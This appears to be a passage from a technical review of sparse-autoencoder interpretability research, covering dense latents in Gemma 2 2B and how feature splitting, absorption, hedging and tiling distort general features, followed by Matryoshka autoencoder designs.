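The pairs may occur only in autoencoders. Anthropic looked for them among the dense features of a cross-layer transcoder, a related tool that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing an activation, and found none. The two dense features whose meanings were closest to opposite, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic's researchers don't think this contradicts the autoencoder results, because an autoencoder latent stands for part of a representation and a transcoder feature for part of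 a computation, and the two need not have the same geometry.

### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using a published set of JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer. Each class has its own automatic test:

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | above 0.4, positive or negative |
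| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies where it hardly affects the choice of next token | above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, that begin with the same character | at least 0.9 |
| Meaningful-word | How well the word's part of speech predicts firing | above 0.75 |
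| Principal component | Cosine with the direction in which activations vary most | above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues chose these cut-offs to illustrate the classes and don't treat them as exact. A few latents pass two tests and go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order of priority.

**Position.** Sun and colleagues projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto each latent's decoder direction, and compared the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They used the projection because the direction may carry position even when the latent doesn't fire. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The distance from a line break is only a proxy for position in a paragraph. When Sun and colleagues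 added line breaks that changed the formatting but not the meaning, a paragraph latent did not respond to them. Position information is useful on every token because, for example, a network can't predict a full stop well without information about how long the sentence has been so far.

Context-binding latents are dense latents in the middle layers that fire on long unbroken stretches of text and seem to change meaning from one text to the next. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. When a language model was asked to describe one of these two latents using passages from a single text, it gave precise answers, such as references to a particular series of books. When the passages came from several texts, its answers were vague, such as "lists or enumerations of related items". Sun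 and colleagues suggest that the pair's direction works as a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is active.

They tested this by steering. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the longer phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model then continued the text three times, once without steering and once with a push towards each latent. Each push removed the existing component along the pair's line and added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model classified each continuation as closer to one latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear. Among the cases in which steering changed this verdict, the score is the share in which it changed towards the intended latent. The score was 76.5 per cent for one pair and 81.5 per cent for another.

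For the 11 best-scoring pairs, Sun and colleagues repeated the judging with phrases from other texts. The share of unclear verdicts rose from 2.4–5.1 per cent to 53.1–79.8 per cent. That fits the register hypothesis, but much of the rise would probably occur whatever the latents meant. A continuation of an article about a casino will still be about a casino after steering, so it will seldom resemble phrases from an article about healthcare. Running the same comparison on ordinary latents with fixed meanings would show how much of the rise is specific to these pairs. The changes of verdict within a text are better evidence, because both sets of phrases come from the same document. Even so, Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

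**Nullspace.** The model's final matrix turns the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions have almost no effect on these scores, yet activations have large components along them. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured the fraction of each latent's encoder direction that lay in their span. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so this fraction would be about 0.07 for a random direction. At layer 25, it exceeds 0.2 for about 0.4 per cent of latents. Three-quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40 per cent of all dense latents at that layer.

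A direction that hardly affects the scores directly can still affect the model's confidence. The model divides the activation by its overall size before computing the scores, so lengthening the activation along such a direction shrinks every score. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2 and probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. If the network doubles the activation's length by writing along this direction, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73 and 27 per cent. The model still prefers the same token, but the distribution is flatter and has higher entropy.

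Sun and colleagues found a pair that works this way. Its activation closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, and removing it lowers that entropy. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed, as expected if the pair works this way. Removing other latents in the class had negligible effects, so an analyst can learn from the nullspace test where a latent points, but not what it does.

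**Alphabet latents** affect the first letter of the next token. To find them, Sun and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that produces the token scores, which shows the tokens each latent promotes and suppresses. At layer 25, 114 latents qualify, but only 21 are dense. The one for the letter T has a density of 0.16, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. A latent for C has a density of 0.14, while one for tokens that begin with "Cu" has a density of 0.006. The family therefore includes both shared and specialised latents, probably because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents take over parts of a general one. Someone who looked only at the words on which these latents fire would probably miss the pattern.

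Many dense latents in the early layers are meaningful-word latents, which fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues measured this on 10,000 sentences tagged by part of speech. Their score, the AUC, is here the average of two rates, the share of the latent's firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of tokens where it is silent that are other words. Guessing gives 0.5, and many latents reach about 0.8. If both rates are 80 per cent, one firing in five is on a word outside the description, so the label is only approximate. In one pair at layer 2, the first latent fires on meaningful words and the second fires on proper nouns as well as words such as "the" and "in", although proper nouns count as meaningful words in the test.

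**Principal component.** One antipodal pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Covering this direction greatly reduces the reconstruction error, which would explain why a dictionary learns such latents. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removes them nor adds many more. The other dense latents have no large component along this direction, or even along the top five principal components, so capturing variance does not explain most dense latents. The pair that reconstructs the first component has no obvious meaning.

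### A real subspace with arbitrary axes

The ablation test concerns the subspace as a whole, so its result would be the same if the individual latents were arbitrary axes within it. There are good reasons to think that many of them are.

Suppose every token has two quantities, such as its position in the sentence, $a$, and its position in the paragraph, $b$, and each quantity has its own direction. An autoencoder could give each quantity an antipodal pair of latents. It could also rotate both axes by 45 degrees and represent $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the first code has the values 2 and 1, and the second has about 2.12 and 0.71. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents, so the L0 penalty is the same for both.

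For sparse features, the choice of axes does matter. If $b$ is usually zero, the matching axes use one latent on most tokens instead of the two that rotated axes use. Sparsity favours the network's own axes only because most features are absent most of the time, which isn't true of dense features. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and may have encountered it. Their sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents were hard to separate, partly because line breaks and full stops tend to occur together, and perhaps also because some latents mix the two quantities.

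The workshop paper gives more direct evidence that the subspace is stable, since the dense latents changed across random seeds while the subspace they spanned stayed the same. A comparison of layers in the full study also supports this. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by the densest latents at each pair of layers, where 0 degrees means full overlap. The angles were small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, and large between the last few layers and the rest. For random sets of 100 non-dense latents, the angles were close to 90 degrees for all pairs of layers. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the small angles mean that separate training runs produced dense latents spanning much the same subspace within each of those two groups of layers.

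A claim about what a single latent means, such as latent 4,341, therefore needs more support than a claim about a whole layer, such as "layer 5 keeps track of position in the sentence". The claim about the layer can be sound even if no single latent measures that position cleanly.

### How much remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents they found. The nullspace and alphabet classes together may account for as much as 60 per cent of those at layer 25, but classing a latent as nullspace often explains little about its function. The researchers suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than dense features, and they know of no reliable way to distinguish the two.

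Anthropic's researchers had somewhat more success. They examined the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six, including newlines, commas and content words. They had expected dense features to split into narrower ones in a transcoder this large. Because these ten did not split, the researchers suspect that all of them have some interpretable role. They present this conclusion, which rests on only ten features, as preliminary.

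Zhang and Wang (2026) assessed hundreds of autoencoders in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and reached a less favourable view. They weight each latent by its dominance, which is its average share of the total activation on an input. The ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8 per cent of that total, and more than 30 per cent in some autoencoders. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the others and more often had near-duplicates in the same dictionary. Sun and colleagues saw no near-duplicates among their dense latents, but they studied far fewer autoencoders, and a dominant latent need not be dense. Making the code sparser does not solve the problem, since a lower L0 went with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size for GPT-2 Small.

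Some autoencoders are so dense that the case for real dense features hardly applies to them. In one reported autoencoder for Pythia, 10.18 per cent of the latents fire more than 90 per cent of the time. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense alphabet latents are about a fifth of the dense latents, so roughly 105 of some 16,000 latents, or 0.6 per cent, fire on more than a tenth of tokens. The Pythia figure implies that L0, the number of latents active on an average token, is at least 9.2 per cent of the dictionary size. That would be at least 375 latents in a dictionary of 4,096, or at least 3,000 in one of 32,768. Such a code is barely sparse, and a weak sparsity penalty or a failed training run is a more likely cause than thousands of features that the network uses all the time. The ablate-and-retrain test could settle the matter, but without running it we can't assume that the Gemma result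 holds for this autoencoder.

### A procedure for a single dense latent

The tests above can be put in an order that begins with the cheapest and leaves interventions until there is a hypothesis to test.

1. Look at the whole dictionary first. If several per cent of its latents fire on most tokens, choose another autoencoder or train a sparser one before interpreting anything.
2. Search for an antipodal partner. If the score is above 0.9 and both cosines are negative, subtract the partner's activation from the latent's own and interpret the signed result. The projection of the raw activation onto the decoder direction is an alternative that also covers values below the thresholds.
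3. Compare the signed value with simple properties of the text, such as position and part of speech, and with the first principal component. Where two properties go together, find or write texts that separate them, as Sun and colleagues did by adding line breaks.
4. Examine the latent's output. List the tokens that the decoder direction promotes and suppresses, and measure how much of the encoder direction lies in the nullspace. This step matters most in the last layers, where firing patterns reveal little.
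5. Obtain one description from passages in a single text and another from passages in many texts, sampled across the full range of values and not only from the top. If the description is precise within a text and vague across texts, the latent may be context-binding, but it may also be a mixture.
6. Remove or amplify the direction and measure the effect that the hypothesis predicts, for example on entropy, on the first letter of the next token or on the topic. Do the same with random latents of similar density and strength, since any large change to an activation is likely to disturb the output somehow.
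7. Predict the proposed quantity from the latent alone, and then from all the dense latents at that layer together, using text that played no part in forming the hypothesis. If the whole set does much better, attribute the quantity to the subspace. If neither does well, record the latent as unexplained and keep it in the density-weighted average.

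## Recognising when specialised latents hide a general one

Density and breadth are measured on latents, and a latent can be much narrower than the feature it seems to represent. This is most likely where one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog", because keeping a general latent active beside a specific one does little to reduce the training loss. The general feature may then have no latent of its own (splitting), a latent that fails to fire on some inputs where the feature is present (absorption), or a latent that mixes it with other features (hedging). In the first two cases, an analyst who sorts latents by density will mistake a shared feature for a specialised one.

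### Splitting

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as occurring when the inputs that activate a broad latent in a small dictionary are roughly the union of the inputs that activate several narrow latents in a larger one, with little overlap between the narrow latents' inputs. Splitting happens for the same reason that the "blue square" latent forms, because activating one closely fitting latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two.

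In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case of a feature split between two latents at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they train a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They score it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and count a split when an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent raised it by as much as 0.01. They found more splits in sparser autoencoders.

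Splitting does little harm once noticed, because the two latents together recover "begins with L". Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still has a latent, and that latent's top examples look right.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature has direction $p$ and its child has direction $c$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The parent occurs alone on 9 per cent of tokens and with the child on 1 per cent. The child never occurs alone. A dictionary with two latents can represent this in two ways:

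| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations when only the parent is present (9%) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations when both are present (1%) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Total activation per token (L1) | 0.11 | 0.104 |

Both codes reconstruct every token perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty, which is absorption by either measure. The parent latent keeps its decoder direction $p$, but its encoder direction becomes $p - c$. On a token with both features, the encoder gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent latent does not activate.

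Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version in which absorption can be partial. A parameter $\delta$ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption), and reconstruction is perfect throughout. Their proof leaves the length of the decoder directions free, which puts the L1 cost of full absorption at 0.10. With lengths held at 1, the total activation on a token with both features is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

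This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so each small step towards absorption lowers an L1 penalty. An L0 penalty falls only at the last step, when the parent latent switches off.

TopK designs have no such penalty, but they still benefit when a parent latent stays silent, because this frees a place for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error. In a toy experiment with twelve known features, Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder too. In a simpler experiment with four features and an L1 penalty, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, that pair showed absorption and the other two features were unaffected.

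Real features vary in strength, so the parent latent may weaken rather than stop firing when the child is present. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature, its latent fired at 0.22 on tokens where both features had strength 1. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. This happens because a combined latent represents parent and child in a fixed ratio, and the parent latent adds any parent strength that is missing. The parent latent can also weaken when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. When 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent dropped to 0.67 on tokens with both.

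Absorbing one child feature barely changes the parent latent's density, but absorbing several can reduce it substantially. For example, a parent feature present on 10 per cent of tokens might have six children, each present on a separate 1 per cent. If the parent and children all have separate latents, an average of 0.16 of these latents are active per token. Absorption reduces the average to 0.10, because the parent latent no longer fires on the 6 per cent of tokens where a child is present. Its density is then 0.04, well below the threshold for a dense latent, although the parent feature is still present on one token in ten.

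The distortion can be just as bad for breadth. Suppose the corpus has ten domains of equal size, the parent occurs on 10 per cent of tokens in each, and each child belongs to a single domain. A child that occurs on 1 per cent of all tokens then occurs on 10 per cent of the tokens in its domain, which includes every token where the parent occurs there. The parent latent never fires in six of the ten domains, and its effective number of domains falls from 10 to 4, so anyone relying on these figures would call it specialised.

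### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues chose a token's first letter as their general feature because they could check it on every token. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to give, and took the activations at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on those activations and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. These latents respond to the first letter of the current token, unlike the alphabet latents at layer 25, which affect the next token.

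No autoencoder matched the probes. With a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they missed few words but fired on many wrong ones.

Latent 6510 at layer 3 seems to represent "begins with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on it instead and responds to variants of the word, such as "SHORT". Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

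A causal test supports this reading. Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the S component of the "short" latent rather than on anything else it encodes.

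They turned the case into a rate in four steps:

1. Use a k-sparse probe to find the main latent for a letter, or several if the feature has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of removing each active latent.
4. Count an absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0, then divide the count by all the tokens the probe classified correctly.

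The absorption rate rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity, and varied widely between letters. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspection but report that a wide range of values gives similar results.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores parent latents that only weaken and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word itself has little effect.

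It is less clear how far the rate applies to other features. Every word has exactly one first letter, and large dictionaries contain many latents for single words, so many specialised latents can absorb each first-letter feature. Features such as "legal prose" or "dog" may have fewer specialised latents to absorb them.

### Hedging in a small dictionary

Absorption requires a latent for the child. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when the dictionary has no room for one. The same parent and child, with only one latent between them, illustrate the effect.

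If the latent points along $p$, it reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child on 1 per cent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.0100. Now tilt it slightly towards $c$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The error is approximately

$$0.09\,\varepsilon^2 + 0.01\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

Tilting increases the error on parent-only tokens in proportion to the square of the tilt, but reduces the error on tokens with both features in proportion to the tilt itself, so a small tilt always lowers the overall error. The best tilt is about 0.11, which lowers the error to 0.0089. In one of the cases that Chanin and colleagues plotted, the parent occurs alone on 30 per cent of tokens and with the child on 10 per cent, and the same calculation gives a drop in error from 0.100 to 0.070.

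A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same tokens as before and its density stays at the correct value of 0.10. Its activation strength changes to 0.99 on parent-only tokens and 1.10 on tokens with both parent and child. The top examples would then all contain the child, and someone who read only those would describe a general latent as a specialised one.

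Hedging can occur when features are merely correlated, without a strict hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. If they are positively correlated but either can occur alone, a strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because a mixed latent would fire on additional tokens.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real autoencoders by adding 64 latents to a trained one and continuing to train it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. In one trial, they added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that moved away from it the most tracked "rel", an attribute used for such links and plausibly the parent feature.

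Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It was far more severe in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but never reached zero. The nonzero result is less certain than the trend, because they corrected for chance with random directions. New latents point where activations vary a lot, and ordinary training noise probably moves old latents in those directions too, so the correction may be too small.

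Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but increases hedging, and making it larger does the reverse, so changing its size can't solve both problems. Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input, reduce absorption but introduce hedging in the small inner dictionaries.

### When one general latent replaces its children

A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the specific latents and leave only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the penalty at which this gives a lower training loss than keeping the specific latents. They call the result absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of the "short" example, where the specific latent remained and the general one did not fire on that word.

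In their model, each child is the parent direction $v$ plus a part of its own, with length $\alpha$ and perpendicular to everything else. When $k$ children are active, the activation contains $k$ times $v$ and $k$ separate parts. One latent per child gives perfect reconstruction at a cost of $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active latent. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus the missing parts, $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

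$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.3 for six. Zhang and colleagues argue that the threshold for Matryoshka autoencoders falls to $\alpha^2$, which is 0.25 here, if the innermost latent points along the parent.

The formula assumes that the children occur independently, that the parent never occurs without a child, and that the parent's strength grows with the number of children. It also assumes an L0 penalty, while the released autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied use TopK. It compares only the two pure codes, although a trained dictionary can hold parent and child latents together. Most importantly, at least two children must be active at once. With only one active, using a parent latent always incurs a higher penalty, so the threshold does not apply to a token that is just the word "apple".

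In artificial data, the predicted threshold was within 15 per cent of the observed one in all 30 settings. But this check compared the losses of the same two codes, so it tests little beyond the averaging over different numbers of children. Trained TopK autoencoders, a better test, matched the prediction to within one step of $k$ in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues studied real activations from a small model, Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They measured how much better a dictionary's decoder directions match a family's common direction than the directions of its individual members. A lower threshold should go with a larger advantage for the common direction. In families set aside for the final test, the correlation between the two was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. An earlier, preregistered measure failed, with +0.41 where they required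 −0.6 or lower. They developed the successful measure afterwards, on other families.

Those correlations only weakly support the formula itself. Zhang and colleagues estimated the threshold using family size instead of the number of active children. For families of four to ten members, the factor $k/(k-1)$ ranges only from 1.11 to 1.33, so the estimate mostly reflects how much the members differ. A prominent common direction in families of similar words would be unsurprising under almost any theory.

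### Which pairs of latents stay apart

Absorption and hedging are cases of a more general limit on which latents can coexist. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can lower its loss. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and an encoder that finds the best code for every input.

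For a pair of latents whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, the condition can be written in terms of the activation $f_2$ of the second latent and its mean $m_2$. Over the tokens on which the first latent is silent,

$$\min \frac{f_2}{m_2} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max \frac{f_2}{m_2}$$

The same must hold with the two latents swapped. In the example with separate latents, the child is never active when the parent is inactive, so the maximum is 0. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must point in the same direction. A general latent and a latent that fires only when it does can't both belong to an optimal dictionary, however different their directions.

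After absorption, the combined latent has an activation of 1.41 on tokens where the parent latent is inactive, and its mean activation is 0.014. The ratio of these values is 100, far above the required 0.29, so the pair is stable. Splitting produces stability in the same way, by making the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one narrow latent means "none of the other children".

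Latents for independent sparse features easily meet the condition, since each takes its full range of values while the other is off. Latents for mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also meet it easily if each is off at least half the time. A related condition, which concerns features the dictionary leaves out, implies hedging. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction.

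Dorrell tested the pair condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, using text like the autoencoder's training data, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs. The test is lenient because a sparse latent's mean activation is so small that one ordinary firing without the other latent is usually enough to pass. A pair can therefore satisfy the condition even if its latents nearly always fire together.

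Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English text, fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. A parent-child relation that appears only on unfamiliar text may therefore reflect the text more than the dictionary.

Using one closely fitting latent is sparser than using two, so latents can keep splitting as the dictionary grows. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every distinct direction in the data. How specialised the latents are therefore depends on how many the analyst allowed.

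### Many latents along one continuous feature

A feature manifold is a feature with a continuous range of values in two or more dimensions, such as a position on a circle, unlike the features so far, which were either present or absent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the latents tile it, each firing on one arc. With more latents, the arcs become shorter and the loss falls slightly. Someone who read these latents one by one would see two dozen specialised features where the network has a single general one.

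Tiling could also crowd out rare features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and covering a manifold with $n$ latents leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-b}$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, further tiling of common manifolds pays better than a latent for something new, and the number of features found by $N$ latents grows only as

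$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this. They suggest that $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, based on slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in the firing rates of Gemma latents ranked by frequency. But in their model that slope is $-(1+a)$, which would make $a$ negative, so the slopes are not evidence for the bad case.

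There is also evidence against it. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, as they would for features that vary in strength, tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension. Each pair of latents then covers the positive and negative halves of one axis, like the antipodal pairs among dense latents.

Heavy tiling should leave many latents with a near-parallel neighbour. With 24 latents spaced evenly on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents per dictionary with a neighbour above that similarity, and only in some dictionaries. In the one dictionary they examined more closely, these neighbours never fired across more than 250 million tokens. Near-parallel latents were more common in an autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1, though these could be duplicates.

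### Telling the cases apart

The four cases leave different traces:

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging | Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for the general feature | None | Present, with gaps | Present, but mixed | None |
| Its response to a child | – | Weak or absent | Slightly too strong | – |
| Its encoder and decoder | – | Differ | Agree | – |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Narrower latents | More gaps | Cleaner latents | Shorter arcs, up to a limit |

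If the general feature can be labelled, the most direct test compares the latent with a linear probe trained on the raw activations. In the example with six children, a good probe would detect the feature on 10 per cent of tokens, while the latent would fire on 4 per cent. For the tokens the latent misses, the analyst calculates how much each active latent contributes to the component along the probe's direction. The combined latents would supply the whole component on these tokens. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this measure instead of removing latents one at a time. It works at every layer and can include partial absorption, but it doesn't show that the model uses the component.

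Increases in F1 are a less reliable guide to whether a feature has been split or absorbed. With six children, the parent latent alone has a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. Adding the combined latents one by one raises F1 by between 0.05 and 0.10 each, so under the 0.03 rule these would count as six splits and no absorption. When the first combined latent is added, the increase would fall below 0.03 only if its child covered less than about 3 per cent of the parent's tokens. Single words usually cover less than this when the parent is a letter, so the rule suits the first-letter task. For broader children, it is better to report how much of the feature each latent covers than to label the feature as split or absorbed.

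Without labels, many researchers look for pairs in which the parent latent fires whenever the child does. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this activation coverage and shows that it is not enough. Dense latents can meet the condition by chance. For example, a latent that fires on 90 per cent of tokens has a 35 per cent chance of firing on all ten tokens where an unrelated latent fires. In one case, the coverage test assigned three children to a parent latent, but one of them represented a different concept and coincided only with spurious low activations of the parent. A second condition, based on reconstruction, identified the mismatch.

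Coverage also misses absorbed pairs, because absorption stops the two latents from firing together. A better sign of absorption is two latents that seldom fire together although their decoder directions overlap. In the example, the parent's decoder has a cosine of 0.71 with the combined latent's. The cosine between the parent's encoder and decoder is also 0.71 when one child is absorbed, and 0.38 when six are. Encoders can differ from decoders for other reasons, so a low cosine is a reason to look for gaps, not proof of them.

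A high cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions does not rule out hedging, because hedging tilts both directions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues exclude hedging because the latents they examined have a median encoder-decoder cosine of 0.94, but that figure is better evidence against strong absorption than against hedging. To test for hedging, the analyst has to add latents, continue training and check whether the old decoder directions change more than they do in a copy without the added latents.

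In both tiling and absorption, latents with overlapping directions activate on different inputs. An analyst can tell the two apart by projecting the activations onto the space the latents span, where values of a continuous feature fill in a curve and separate children form clusters with gaps between them. The days of the week could show both patterns, with seven clusters arranged in a ring. In that case, both the seven latents and the ring are worth reporting, because the latents alone don't show the order of the days.

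## Training dictionaries that separate general from specialised latents

Because standard training favours absorption, several newer designs change the loss or the architecture so that training penalises silencing a parent latent. They differ in how much structure they impose on the dictionary, and the more they impose, the less we can learn about the network from that structure.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

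Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first 6,144 must do so too, and so on through five sizes up to the full 65,536. If $M$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

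$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

plus a term that revives dead latents. There is only one encoder, and BatchTopK selects the active latents once, over the whole dictionary. The five reconstructions differ only in how many of those latents they may use. An early latent contributes to all five, while a latent in the last group contributes to only one.

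The parent and child from the previous section show why this protects the parent latent. The parent occurs alone on 9 per cent of tokens and with the child on 1 per cent. Suppose the parent latent comes first and the dictionary sizes are one and two. With separate latents, the first reconstruction misses the child on 1 per cent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.01. After absorption, the parent latent is inactive on those tokens, so the first reconstruction misses both features and its error doubles to 0.02. The second reconstruction is perfect either way. Absorption still reduces the average number of active latents per token by 0.01, but this outweighs the extra error only if the penalty per active latent is greater than 1. With a penalty that high, a standard autoencoder would not activate a latent for a feature of strength 1 at all.

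The same calculation shows why Matryoshka training introduces hedging. The first reconstruction is most accurate when the parent latent tilts towards the child by about 0.11, as in a dictionary with only one latent, while the second is most accurate with no tilt. Minimising the two errors together gives a tilt of about 0.06, so the parent latent stays slightly contaminated by the child feature even though the child has its own latent.

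The loss gives the early places to the latents that most reduce error over all tokens, which favours common and strong features, and it has no term for generality. *Tree SAE* used a Matryoshka autoencoder for GPT-2 Small as a baseline, and the first 1,536 of its 24,576 latents supplied 20.7 of the 32 active on an average token. These early latents were active on 1.3 per cent of tokens on average, about 50 times as often as the last 10,752. A rare parent, such as the latent for base64, could easily end up in the same late group as its children. The last group in the main experiment has 34,816 latents. Latents in the same group contribute to the same reconstructions, so the incentive for absorption is as strong there as in an ordinary dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues tried avoiding fixed groups by drawing new sizes at random for each batch, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on their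 evaluations.

The Matryoshka design works well for common features. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent for that name had absorbed it. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on the name.

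Bussmann and colleagues then compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary one. It explained 70 per cent of the variance rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of its scores improved or held steady, while those of other designs often got worse. But first letters suit this design because most are common enough to get latents early in the dictionary, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles rare parent features.

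*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general and useful but does not guarantee that the same valuable ones return in another run or at another sparsity level. It proposes reusing a core of latents in training. This could make dictionaries easier to compare, but a latent that recurs because the analyst carried it over does not count as reproduced.

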